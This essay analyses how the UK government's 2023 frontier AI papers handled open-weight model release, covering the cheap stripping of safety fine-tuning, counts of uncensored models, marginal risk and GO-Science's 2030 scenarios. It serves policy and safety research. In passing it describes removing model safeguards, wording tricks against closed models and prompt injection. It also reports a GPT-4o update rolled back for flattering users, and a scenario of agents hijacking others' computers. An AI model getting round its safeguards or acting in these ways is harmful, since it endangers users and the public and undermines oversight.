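# How the UK government's 2023 frontier AI papers treated open model release

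## What open release means and how the 2023 papers came about

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the week before, it published four papers on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The main one, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. It came with two annexes: *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which looks ahead to 2030, and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The fourth paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, lists safety practices that developers could adopt. None of the papers was a statement of government policy.

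All four papers touch on open release, where a developer puts a model online for anyone to download, run and modify. In 2023, most of the leading companies let people use their best models over the internet but not download them. Meta was the main exception. The difference matters for safety because a company can switch off an online service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. It also matters for research and competition, since outsiders can only freely examine how a model works or build on it if they have a copy.

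### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. The UK government compares the weights to adjustable dials in its glossary. Training begins with the dials at random settings. The model guesses the next word of a document, and the training software checks the guess against the real word and turns the dials slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After millions or billions of documents, the model is better than people at guessing the next word, and whatever it has learned about chemistry, French or computer code is stored in the dial settings.

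The result is a file. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each they come to 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Producing such a file is the expensive part: the UK government put the development cost of the most capable models of 2023 in the tens of millions of pounds, and expected hundreds of millions or more before long. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending for roughly nothing. (Using it is another matter. As the UK government pointed out in Annex A, even running an open model takes more computing power than an average academic group has.)

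The vast majority of the computing goes into this first stage, pre-training. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adjusts the same weights using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model good at specialised tasks and to train it to refuse dangerous requests. A model has no particular tendency to refuse such requests after pre-training alone, so it learns to do so from examples of refusals. But because this training works by changing the weights, a person who has the weights can reverse it with more fine-tuning. The UK government judged in 2023 that this was relatively cheap.

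For the ways in which a developer can deploy a model, the government borrowed a diagram from the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. It has three basic options:

- In-house only: the developer does not release the model outside the company.
- Closed source: the developer gives controlled access through an application programming interface, or API.
- Open source: the developer releases the trained weights.

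With an API, users send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore log or block requests, close accounts, fix the model quickly or withdraw it. Once the weights are released, users can run their own copies on hardware the developer doesn't control, so the only safeguards left are those built into the weights, which fine-tuning can remove.

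The three options are points on a scale. A developer can also share weights with a few chosen researchers, or let API customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. In a footnote, the UK government referred readers to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* for finer gradations. Solaiman was also one of the discussion paper's outside reviewers. Weights kept in-house can still be stolen, and a thief who copies them can do everything with them that someone who downloads openly released weights can.

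"Open source" is a loose label for the third option. In ordinary software, it means that the developer publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Nobody can read a model's weights and see how it works, and nobody can rebuild the model without the training data and training code, which developers often keep back. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 2 but not the training data, and the licence requires the very largest companies to ask permission first. "Open-weight model" is a more accurate name for such a model. The government did not make this distinction in 2023. In the discussion paper it preferred "open release" and noted that people often call this open source, but in the annexes it wrote "open-source models" throughout.

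The loose wording matters little for misuse, because somebody who wants to abuse a model needs the weights but not the training data, and is unlikely to be put off by a licence. It matters more for the benefits of openness. In Annex A, the UK government credited open systems with helping a wider community of developers to spot biases and faults, but how much they help depends on what the developer has published besides the weights. For example, it is hard to trace a bias to its origin in the training data without access to that data.

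### What counted as frontier AI

For the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 this mostly meant the large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

Others had defined the term differently. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, traced much of the summit's focus to "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper that researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations had published in July 2023. That paper reserved the term for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The government dropped the danger requirement but still defined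 frontier models by how they compare with other models.

The scope of the summit depended partly on how dangerous a system could be. A figure near the start of the discussion paper sorts AI systems into four groups. The summit covered frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, meaning systems built for one kind of task that could do serious harm (the example is a model for bioengineering). It excluded low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that were not among the best.

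Read strictly, this last exclusion left most of the general-purpose models that anyone could download in autumn 2023 outside the summit's scope. The UK government wrote in Annex B that open models had mostly lagged behind the frontier so far, and in Annex A it expected them to keep improving while remaining behind. Yet the discussion paper gives open release as one of the reasons why it is hard to track how people use *frontier* AI. The open model named in that passage is Alpaca, a small model far behind the frontier that Stanford researchers had trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

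There are ways to make sense of this. The government was worried about the next models more than the existing ones. In its introduction to the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it warned that models many times more powerful might arrive soon and that "by default they could be made available to a wide range of actors". One company with a habit of publishing weights was also a plausible builder of such a model: in Annex A the UK government listed Meta beside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the few companies likely to develop frontier AI in the near future. If Meta reached the frontier and kept publishing, the most capable model in the world might be one that anyone could download. And some open tools came into scope by the other door. Developers often open-source biological design tools, narrow systems that help to design proteins and other biological agents,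 and the more dangerous of these would count as dangerous narrow AI. (The discussion paper itself has little on narrow systems, which the government mostly set aside to keep the paper short of its full subject.)

The word "today's" still causes a problem because it makes the scope depend on how a model ranks against others. Suppose a developer openly releases a model in 2025 that matches the best closed model of 2023. It has frontier capabilities by the 2023 standard but is sub-frontier by the 2025 standard, so a summit with the same scope would leave it out, even though it gives the same help with a cyberattack. The release may add less danger than it would have in 2023, since defenders have had two years with models at least as good. But that has to be checked for each capability, and a scope based on rank excludes the model without checking. Such a scope also fits poorly with the UK government's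 reasoning in Annex A, where a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it.

The government limited the scope to frontier AI to spare smaller firms. In its process guidance, it did not expect organisations working at a lower level of risk to consider the full range of measures. It added that responsible capability scaling, which means setting risk thresholds in advance and tying safety measures to each, was not designed for non-frontier systems. That seems fair for a start-up with a modest chatbot. It is less obviously right to treat a large company the same way, as the 2023 scope does, when that company releases last year's frontier capabilities to everyone at once.

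### From the White Paper to Bletchley Park

The papers came at the end of a busy eight months.

- March 2023: the government publishes its AI Regulation White Paper, which sets out what the UK government calls a pro-innovation approach to the risks of AI.
- Over the following months: the government builds up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), its second progress report, comes out on 30 October.
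- July: Meta releases Llama 2. In the same month many leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments, and six of the nine processes in the later UK guidance build on these.
- 4 September: the UK government publishes five objectives for the summit, among them a shared understanding of frontier risks and measures for individual companies to take. None of the five mentions how developers release their models.
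- 25 September: the UK government publishes its introduction to the summit.
- 25 October: the discussion paper and its two annexes go up on GOV.UK, the government's website.
- 27 October: the process guidance follows, together with the safety policies of six companies.
- 1–2 November: the summit takes place. On the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agree the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

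GOV.UK dates the discussion paper 25 October, but the UK government's accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presents it as published on Thursday 26 October. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on AI that day and announced a new AI Safety Institute to test models.

### Who wrote the papers, and with what authority

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy, wrote the discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) to inform the talks at Bletchley. The paper names no individual authors. A note after the cover of the PDF edition says that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The note also says that the paper does not represent the views of the eight outside experts who reviewed it, including the computer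 scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, so its passage on open release cannot be cited as their opinion. The government acknowledged that it had concentrated on the evidence for risks, so readers should not expect a full account of the benefits of open release.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote Annex A. GO-Science staff did the research between April and September 2023 and drew on more than 50 experts. The annex is meant to help policymakers plan under uncertainty and is marked "Not a statement of government policy" under its title. In the text, the UK government also said that it was not proposing any policy responses and invited readers to challenge its conclusions.

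Annex B names no author. In the press release, the UK government credited Annex A to GO-Science but described Annex B only as a report drawing on sources that include intelligence assessments. Annex B is short, looks no further than 2025, and has no disclaimer of its own, although the government issued it as an annex to a paper that has one. Readers cannot inspect the intelligence behind it, so its judgements on open models are hard to check except against what happened later.

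The process guidance comes closest to a set of instructions, so the UK government hedged it. The government wrote it for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge and for people trying to understand those companies' safety policies. It called the contents a "potential menu" and said the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". In September, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked leading companies to set out their own policies, and the government organised the request under the same nine headings as the guidance. According to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the six that answered were Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Five of them sold access to their most capable models, while Meta released its model weights for free.

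The government does not appear to have changed what the discussion paper or its annexes say about open release since publishing them, although GOV.UK now marks them "Updated 28 April 2025". The only change logged for that day is the addition of a third annex, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, a longer version of the scenarios in Annex A, which GO-Science had originally prepared to feed into the summit. The discussion paper's passage on open release has the same wording online as in the October 2023 PDF, and the log records no edits to Annex A or Annex B.

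## The DSIT discussion paper on capabilities and risks

The discussion paper runs to about thirty pages, and open release gets less than one of them. The passage is not in the part on misuse, where most readers would look for it. It comes earlier, under the heading "It may be difficult to track how frontier AI systems are deployed or used", which is one of six cross-cutting risk factors. By this the UK government meant technical and social conditions that could make many particular risks worse. (The lack of safety standards is another of the six.)

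The government claimed that open release makes other problems, such as fraud or an attempt to build a biological weapon, harder to deal with, not that publishing weights does harm by itself. How much this matters depends on how much the models help with fraud or weapons, and the government was far less sure about that.

### From permanent release to untracked use

The UK government gave three reasons for tracking how people use frontier models: to monitor misuse, to notice malfunctions, and to establish who is liable when a model has helped to cause harm. It then compared open release with API access. Its argument about open release has three premises:

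1. Open release makes a model permanently available for others to copy, fine-tune and use as they see fit.
2. Fine-tuning is relatively cheap, and people can use it to enhance a model's abilities or to remove its safety features.
3. People can run models in private, especially openly released ones, and nobody is likely to detect it.

The government left readers to infer from the heading that misuse of an openly released model is harder to notice and trace to a person than misuse through an API.

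Only the third premise is directly about tracking. Permanence affects what anyone can do with the information afterwards. If a developer could track its model perfectly and learned that fraudsters were using it, it could close their accounts the same day if the model ran behind an API, but it couldn't stop them if the weights were public. The second premise makes this more serious, because the model in private use may no longer be the one the developer tested.

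*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) restated all three premises with little change. Its co-authors include four people from the UK's AI Security Institute (the later name of the institute that Sunak announced in October 2023) and Yoshua Bengio, who had reviewed the 2023 paper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also starts from the view that risks spread irreversibly once weights are public.

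Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate that publishing a model's weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

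Meta's LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, was already an example in 2023. Meta announced it that February. In a June letter to Meta, published online by Senator Blumenthal's office, US senators complained that within days of the announcement the full model had appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight".

Although open release is permanent, a model can still become harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that websites hosting models can delete them, which is a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions. Deletion does little to stop determined people, who can look for a copy elsewhere or may have saved one.

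The second premise covers two kinds of change, removing a model's safety features and enhancing its capabilities. Most of the later debate has been about the first, but the second may matter as much. Elsewhere in the paper, the UK government described how better tools, prompts and fine-tuning data improve a finished model at a tiny fraction of its original cost. It concluded that "a wide range of actors could cheaply improve frontier AI capabilities" if they had easy access to pre-trained models. It also observed that users frequently discover abilities that the developer's tests missed. This is a problem for any developer who tests a model, finds it harmless and publishes it, because the tests cover only the model as released, and people will go on improving it for years when it can no longer be withdrawn.

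The third premise needs the most qualification. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish three places where people run open models: their own machines, rented general-purpose cloud computers, and hosting services that specialise in AI models. By default the developer can't see any of this use. But a specialised host knows which models it is running, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. How private the use is therefore depends partly on the size of the model. A small model can run on a laptop, but most people would have to rent hardware for the largest, and the rental company would then at least have a record of the customer.

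Open release also makes it harder to deal with malfunctions and liability, the other two reasons for tracking. Malfunctions are harder for the developer to notice because, as Kapoor and colleagues say, developers of open models generally don't receive the logs and feedback that a company collects through its own service. Casper and colleagues describe open models passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries, before they reach the user. If such a model causes harm, the fault could lie with the original developer or with anyone who later modified or redistributed it.

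### The case against relying on APIs

In the same sentence where it raised misuse, the UK government called open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety and beneficial uses of AI. It stated this benefit as fact, but said only that misuse "could" happen. It did not explain the benefit or cite anything to support it.

Kapoor and colleagues explain that some research on how models work inside, and on their security, is impossible without the weights. Researchers also need a model to stay the same if others are to repeat their experiments, and companies regularly retire the models behind their APIs. Safety filters can also prevent some research. One team that used a model to simulate human behaviour, including abusive posts, needed a version without them. More recently, Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making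 independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

The government also described three weaknesses of APIs. The simplest is that they may take less skill and fewer resources to use than open models, which could make misuse easier. In 2023 anyone with a browser could question ChatGPT, but running a large open model took suitable hardware and some technical knowledge. In its section on safe design, the government also reported that simple tricks of wording were often enough to get past the safeguards on closed models. An unskilled criminal might therefore have found an API more useful, though he would have left a record with the company that ran it.

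A model's abilities can also leak through an API that gives out only its answers. Somebody can send a large number of questions to a strong model, collect the replies and fine-tune a weaker model on them, and the weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. The government's example was Alpaca, which learned from GPT-3.5 in this way even though OpenAI had not released GPT-3.5's weights. Alpaca does not have the same safety features as GPT-3.5.

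Alpaca is weaker evidence against APIs than it looks. The Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, and without somebody else's weights they would have had to pay for pre-training first. The leak was also partial, since Alpaca was nowhere near the frontier. Open release hands over the whole model at once, while an API lets abilities out slowly and incompletely, and the developer can cut off access if it notices suspicious patterns of questions.

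The government's last point was that employees or outside attackers might steal the weights of a closed model. It thought developers would have to invest much more in security to hold off the best-resourced attackers. Misuse of a stolen model would be as hard to detect as misuse of an open one, and the stolen model would probably be more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

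In the section on biology, the UK government wrote that the openness of many biological design tools "makes implementing safeguards challenging". It added that frontier AI can operate such tools and make them accessible to more people. The safeguards on closed chatbots therefore matter for open tools too. If a person needs a chatbot's help to use a design tool, the company behind the chatbot can refuse the request even though nobody controls the tool. The company cannot do this if the chatbot is also open.

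### The evidence in the footnotes

The government gave no sources for its premises that release is permanent and that private use is likely to go undetected, although the first hardly needs one. It cited a newspaper article for the claim that people can cheaply remove a model's safety features.

The Washington Post article, by Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023), covers a meeting on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held on 13 September 2023. More than twenty technology executives and campaigners attended, and most of the meeting was closed to the press. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted the full article. Only a couple of its sentences are relevant here. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told attendees that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work. He said the model then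 gave instructions for developing a biological weapon when prompted. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The reporters' sources for the exchange were two people who spoke anonymously, and Meta declined to comment.

This is weak evidence for a factual claim in a government paper. Harris campaigns for regulation, and the reporters did not describe a test that others could repeat or say whether anyone had checked that the instructions were correct. The $800 figure comes from one team and applies to one model.

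The claim was nonetheless right. Researchers have since repeatedly found that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

In the same footnote, the UK government mentioned a 2022 proposal for making harmful fine-tuning more expensive, but thought it too early to judge. In the next footnote, it made the sensible point that people often disregard licences, but gave no source. It supported its claims about leakage through APIs better, citing the Stanford team's own account of Alpaca and two research papers on extracting information through queries, although one is about recovering training data rather than copying abilities. On the security of weights, it cited research that was still "forthcoming", so nobody could check it before the summit.

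### How far modified copies have spread

When the government described in 2023 what people might do with open models, it had no count of what they were actually doing. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, now provides a partial count. The company searched Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, for open-weight models that people had modified to remove their safeguards. It found 3,471 original modified versions uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 per original, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Production of originals rose from an average of about 89 a month until November 2025 to about 338 a month after that.

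The copies are good evidence that open release is permanent. The people who repackage the models are mostly not the people who modified them, so a model can stay available after its maker has taken it down. One account that had published 936 of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies of the same models remained in circulation. However, three accounts made 52% of the copies, while more than a thousand made originals. A hosting website that wanted to reduce the supply would therefore achieve more by acting against a few busy copiers than against everyone who modifies a model.

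The results are mixed on the premise about untracked use. 10a Labs could see which modified models circulate and who publishes them. It also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend them. It classed 411 of these, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for things like hacking or fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Researchers can therefore track the supply of modified models fairly well, but nobody can see from the outside who runs the models or what those users ask them to do.

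The count by 10a Labs is strong evidence that removing safeguards has become routine, but it does not measure harm and has large limitations. 10a Labs used an AI model, GPT-5, to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. It counted uploads on only two public websites and may have counted the same weights more than once. 41% of the uploads were based on models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are popular because they run on a laptop but are far smaller than the most capable open models.

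One of the government's points in favour of open release has weakened since 2023. At the time, an API was easier to use than an open model, which gave some protection against unskilled criminals using open models. People have since put a lot of work into making modified models convenient. Some of the projects that 10a Labs found offer them through ordinary messaging apps, and at least one company sells access to them through its own API, without the usual safeguards.

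### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg's retort contains a serious argument. If a search engine already turns up the same information, releasing a model that can repeat it adds little danger, even if the release is permanent and the model is used in private. The harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools is called its marginal risk. The UK government nearly conceded the point in the paper's section on biology, where it wrote that it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything to tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this. It did not repeat the caveat in the passage on open release, where it was just as important.

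Four months later, Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The last-named author of their paper is Arvind Narayanan, who had sat on DSIT's review panel. For any one kind of misuse, the procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Work out what defences already exist.
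4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. Spell out the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said the studies did not on their own show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not necessarily make the studies wrong.

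Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. The first was using AI to find security holes in software. Attackers and defenders have both had automated tools for this for years, and defenders have better access to their own systems. Keeping a model closed would not obviously help, because its developer would struggle to tell a criminal looking for holes from a security engineer doing the same thing. They judged the marginal risk to be low in early 2024.

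The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to fake such pictures with photo-editing software, but open image models made it far easier for non-experts, and users could fine-tune the models to depict a specific person. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. The practice already had victims, and plausible defences seemed hard to find. The marginal risk was considerable. Later evidence supports this, as Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

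The DSIT passage covers very little by this standard. It describes a real mechanism by which misuse could escape notice, but the government never took one kind of misuse and asked how much worse open release would make it, compared with either existing tools or an API. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, a model might give a criminal a lot of help that a search engine doesn't. If an equally capable model behind an API would give him nearly the same help because its safeguards are poor, then AI has added to the risk but open release has added little more.

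Few others were making such comparisons either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure could not determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it covers only the kinds of misuse somebody has thought of. The second limitation is a particular problem for irreversible releases, because a developer can't withdraw the model when an unforeseen use turns up.

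### Comparisons with web search

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since run the comparison that was missing in 2023, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

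Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

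Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main outcome. Its results do make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. The trial is also relevant to open release because the companies' models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. Participants therefore had something closer to a model with its safeguards removed than to an ordinary chatbot.

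Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a very different result for biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On four of the problem sets, experts without AI were also scored, and novices with AI beat them on three. The results probably differ because AI is much better at supplying knowledge than the manual skill that laboratory work requires. If so, Zuckerberg's retort was too quick, because a model gives people more help than the information they could have looked up.

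Zhang also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. This supports a different argument for open release, that removing safeguards can't add much risk if they block almost nothing. The argument gets weaker as companies improve the safeguards on their closed models. Neither experiment compared open models with closed ones, so the extra risk from open release is still an inference.

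### Future models and risks that add up

People who worry about open release can accept that Llama 2 added little to what a search engine offered, because their concern is later models. A model's low marginal risk is a reason to release it, but not to promise to release the next one. Casper and colleagues argue that open models may soon cross critical risk thresholds, since companies report that their closed models are approaching those thresholds and open models follow some months behind. If a developer waits for clear evidence of harm before it stops publishing weights, the evidence will come from a model it has already published and can't withdraw.

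A second objection is that the baseline can rise with each release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each new open model raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% over the level left by the previous one. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk is about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

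This is close to how developers reason in practice. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before its release in August 2025, it gave more weight than usual to how much the model would add to the harmful capabilities of existing technology, because it could do so little after publishing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with other models, including open models from three Chinese developers. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this makes safety depend on "a moving target". They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

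Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding whether to release a single model, since withholding it protects nobody if an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives. A government has to consider all releases together, so it also needs to know their total risk, which marginal risk leaves out. The DSIT paper was written for governments, and its concern about permanence makes most sense when releases are considered together.

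One alternative is a fixed limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety for models that a developer intends to release openly, for example by setting the threshold for dangerous abilities halfway to the level of a human expert. Such a limit doesn't change when a competitor publishes something more dangerous, but a developer may have to hold back a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

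## The Government Office for Science assessment and its scenarios

Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), was first published in October 2023. It briefly compares open and closed models and sets out five scenarios for 2030, roughly addressing what kind of AI industry model releases could together produce. GO-Science later published a fuller report on the scenarios, and in June 2026 it replaced them with a new set. None of this is government policy. GO-Science wrote the scenarios for officials to test policies against, and stressed each time that they are not predictions.

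### How GO-Science made Annex A

GO-Science consulted 50 or more experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Seven of the people it thanked by name worked for Google DeepMind, which did not release the weights of its leading models. One worked for Stability AI, known for publishing the image model Stable Diffusion, and none worked for Meta, the company whose releases mattered most to openness. GO-Science warned that commercial incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures".

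Four steps led to the scenarios, according to the fuller report, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025):

1. Staff listed 27 things about the future of AI that were both important and uncertain. They grouped these under five headings, which they called critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, constraints and access; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.
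2. For each heading they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Two outcomes for each of five headings give 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds.
3. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13, and GO-Science wrote up five that were diverse and interesting enough.

The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones, so the number of scenarios in which open models cause a disaster is not evidence of how probable such a disaster is.

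The assessment also groups openness with ownership, investment, and the supply of chips and data under one heading. At the extreme GO-Science called controlled access, large technology companies own most models and offer them through APIs, each model takes heavy investment, and chips and data are scarce. At the other extreme, open access, there are more start-ups and open-source developers, people run models on their own machines, each model costs less, and chips and data are plentiful. This grouping leaves no obvious place for a large company that spends heavily on a model and then publishes the weights, as Meta was doing at the time.

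### A few closed models or many open ones

In paragraphs 47 and 48 of Annex A, GO-Science compared an industry full of open models with one that relies on a few closed models. With open models, more people could do harm, and a regulator has "dramatically" more people to deal with. But a larger community of developers can spot biases, risks and faults, and users can tailor the models to their own needs. A few closed models may give criminals fewer opportunities, but a failure or an undetected bias in one of them can spread to everything that depends on it. Access may also be unequal, and a handful of companies may gain too much power, including over the rules they have to follow.

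Open models are harder to regulate than closed ones. A government that wants closed models to refuse requests for help with nerve agents has to persuade or compel perhaps half a dozen companies, and each can comply because it runs its own model. If the model is open, the person who removes its refusals may live anywhere and may not have a company. In the fuller report, GO-Science concluded that laws "might need to cover any potential developer or user" of highly capable open models, but it did not say how a government could enforce such a law.

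GO-Science gave prompt injection as an example of a shared failure. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. If thousands of businesses have built products on one model, a trick that works on the model may work on all of the products. Bias can spread in the same way. If most employers screened job applicants with software based on a single model, an applicant whom the model treated unfairly could be turned down almost everywhere, whereas he would have a chance elsewhere if employers used a variety of models.

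This is an argument against relying on few models, though, not against keeping weights private. If most businesses built on the same open model, they would share its flaws too, and those flaws would be harder to remove because the developer of an open model can't update other people's copies. But outsiders would have a better chance of finding the flaws if the model were open. Elsewhere in Annex A, GO-Science called closed models "intrinsically less transparent" and pointed out that developers often published their own test results without outside review.

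Market concentration is the most important risk on the closed side, because better safeguards don't reduce it. GO-Science was particularly worried about large companies buying start-ups. Its fuller report cited figures showing that five technology companies bought 76 AI start-ups between 2010 and 2021, and that large firms made up 4% of AI firms in the UK but earned 71% of the revenue. These figures aren't much evidence about frontier models, because they cover AI in general and large firms earn most of the revenue in many industries. Training costs are stronger evidence, because few organisations could afford them in 2023.

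GO-Science added that concentration is "perhaps" worse if the companies behind a few closed models have disproportionate influence over how governments regulate them. It gave no example, but the regulation of open release would be one. A company that sells access to a closed model can sincerely believe that publishing weights is dangerous, but a law against publishing them would also remove competitors that give their models away. Officials would have to judge the safety argument while getting much of their technical advice from companies that would benefit from the law.

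It is less clear how far open release protects against concentration. GO-Science noted that open-source projects often depend on large technology companies. Llama 2 let small firms build on a model they could not have afforded to train, but they depended on Meta to produce the next one and release it for free.

GO-Science wrote that a cooperative world with a few tightly controlled models "could pose very different risks" from a divided world with many open ones, but it did not say which would be safer. This seems broadly right, because fraud and excessive corporate power can't be measured in the same unit, and GO-Science had no estimate of the size of either. Its wording was slightly less favourable to open models, since it stated that wide access "increases" the risk of misuse but only that closed models "may" reduce it. In the fuller report, it weakened the first claim to "may increase".

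Paragraphs 47 and 48 also leave out that an open release can't be reversed, a point central to the DSIT discussion paper. The omission makes the two industries look more alike than they are. A government can later break up a monopoly or force a company to open its models to inspectors, but it can't do anything comparable about weights that are already public. Models can also become open unintentionally. GO-Science's list of possible shocks includes a security breach that makes the leading company's models available to everyone.

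### Openness in the five scenarios

In the fuller report, GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 under all five headings. A high score for access means that AI is open and decentralised, and a high score for safety means that the systems are safer. These are the scores for the three headings that matter most here:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
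| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In "Unpredictable advanced AI", a conflict disrupts the supply of chips in the mid-2020s. The large companies can still afford them, but open-source developers have to work on systems that need less computing power. Several well-known researchers leave the large companies to join the open-source developers because they worry about how much power those companies have. GO-Science counted this concentration of power against closed models, and in the scenario it contributes to the development of dangerous open ones. Late in the decade, the open-source developers combine several narrower AI systems and software tools into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

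The agents pursue their goals with little regard for side effects, and some hijack other people's data and computers. Most users try to prevent this, but some have accidents and others cause harm on purpose. The large companies catch up within weeks, but that is long enough for serious damage, and criminals still have the tools afterwards. Cyberattacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe. By 2030, intelligence services are finding terrorist groups that are trying to use the agents to develop biological weapons. The agents also bring large benefits, as academics use them to discover vaccines and materials for storing energy.

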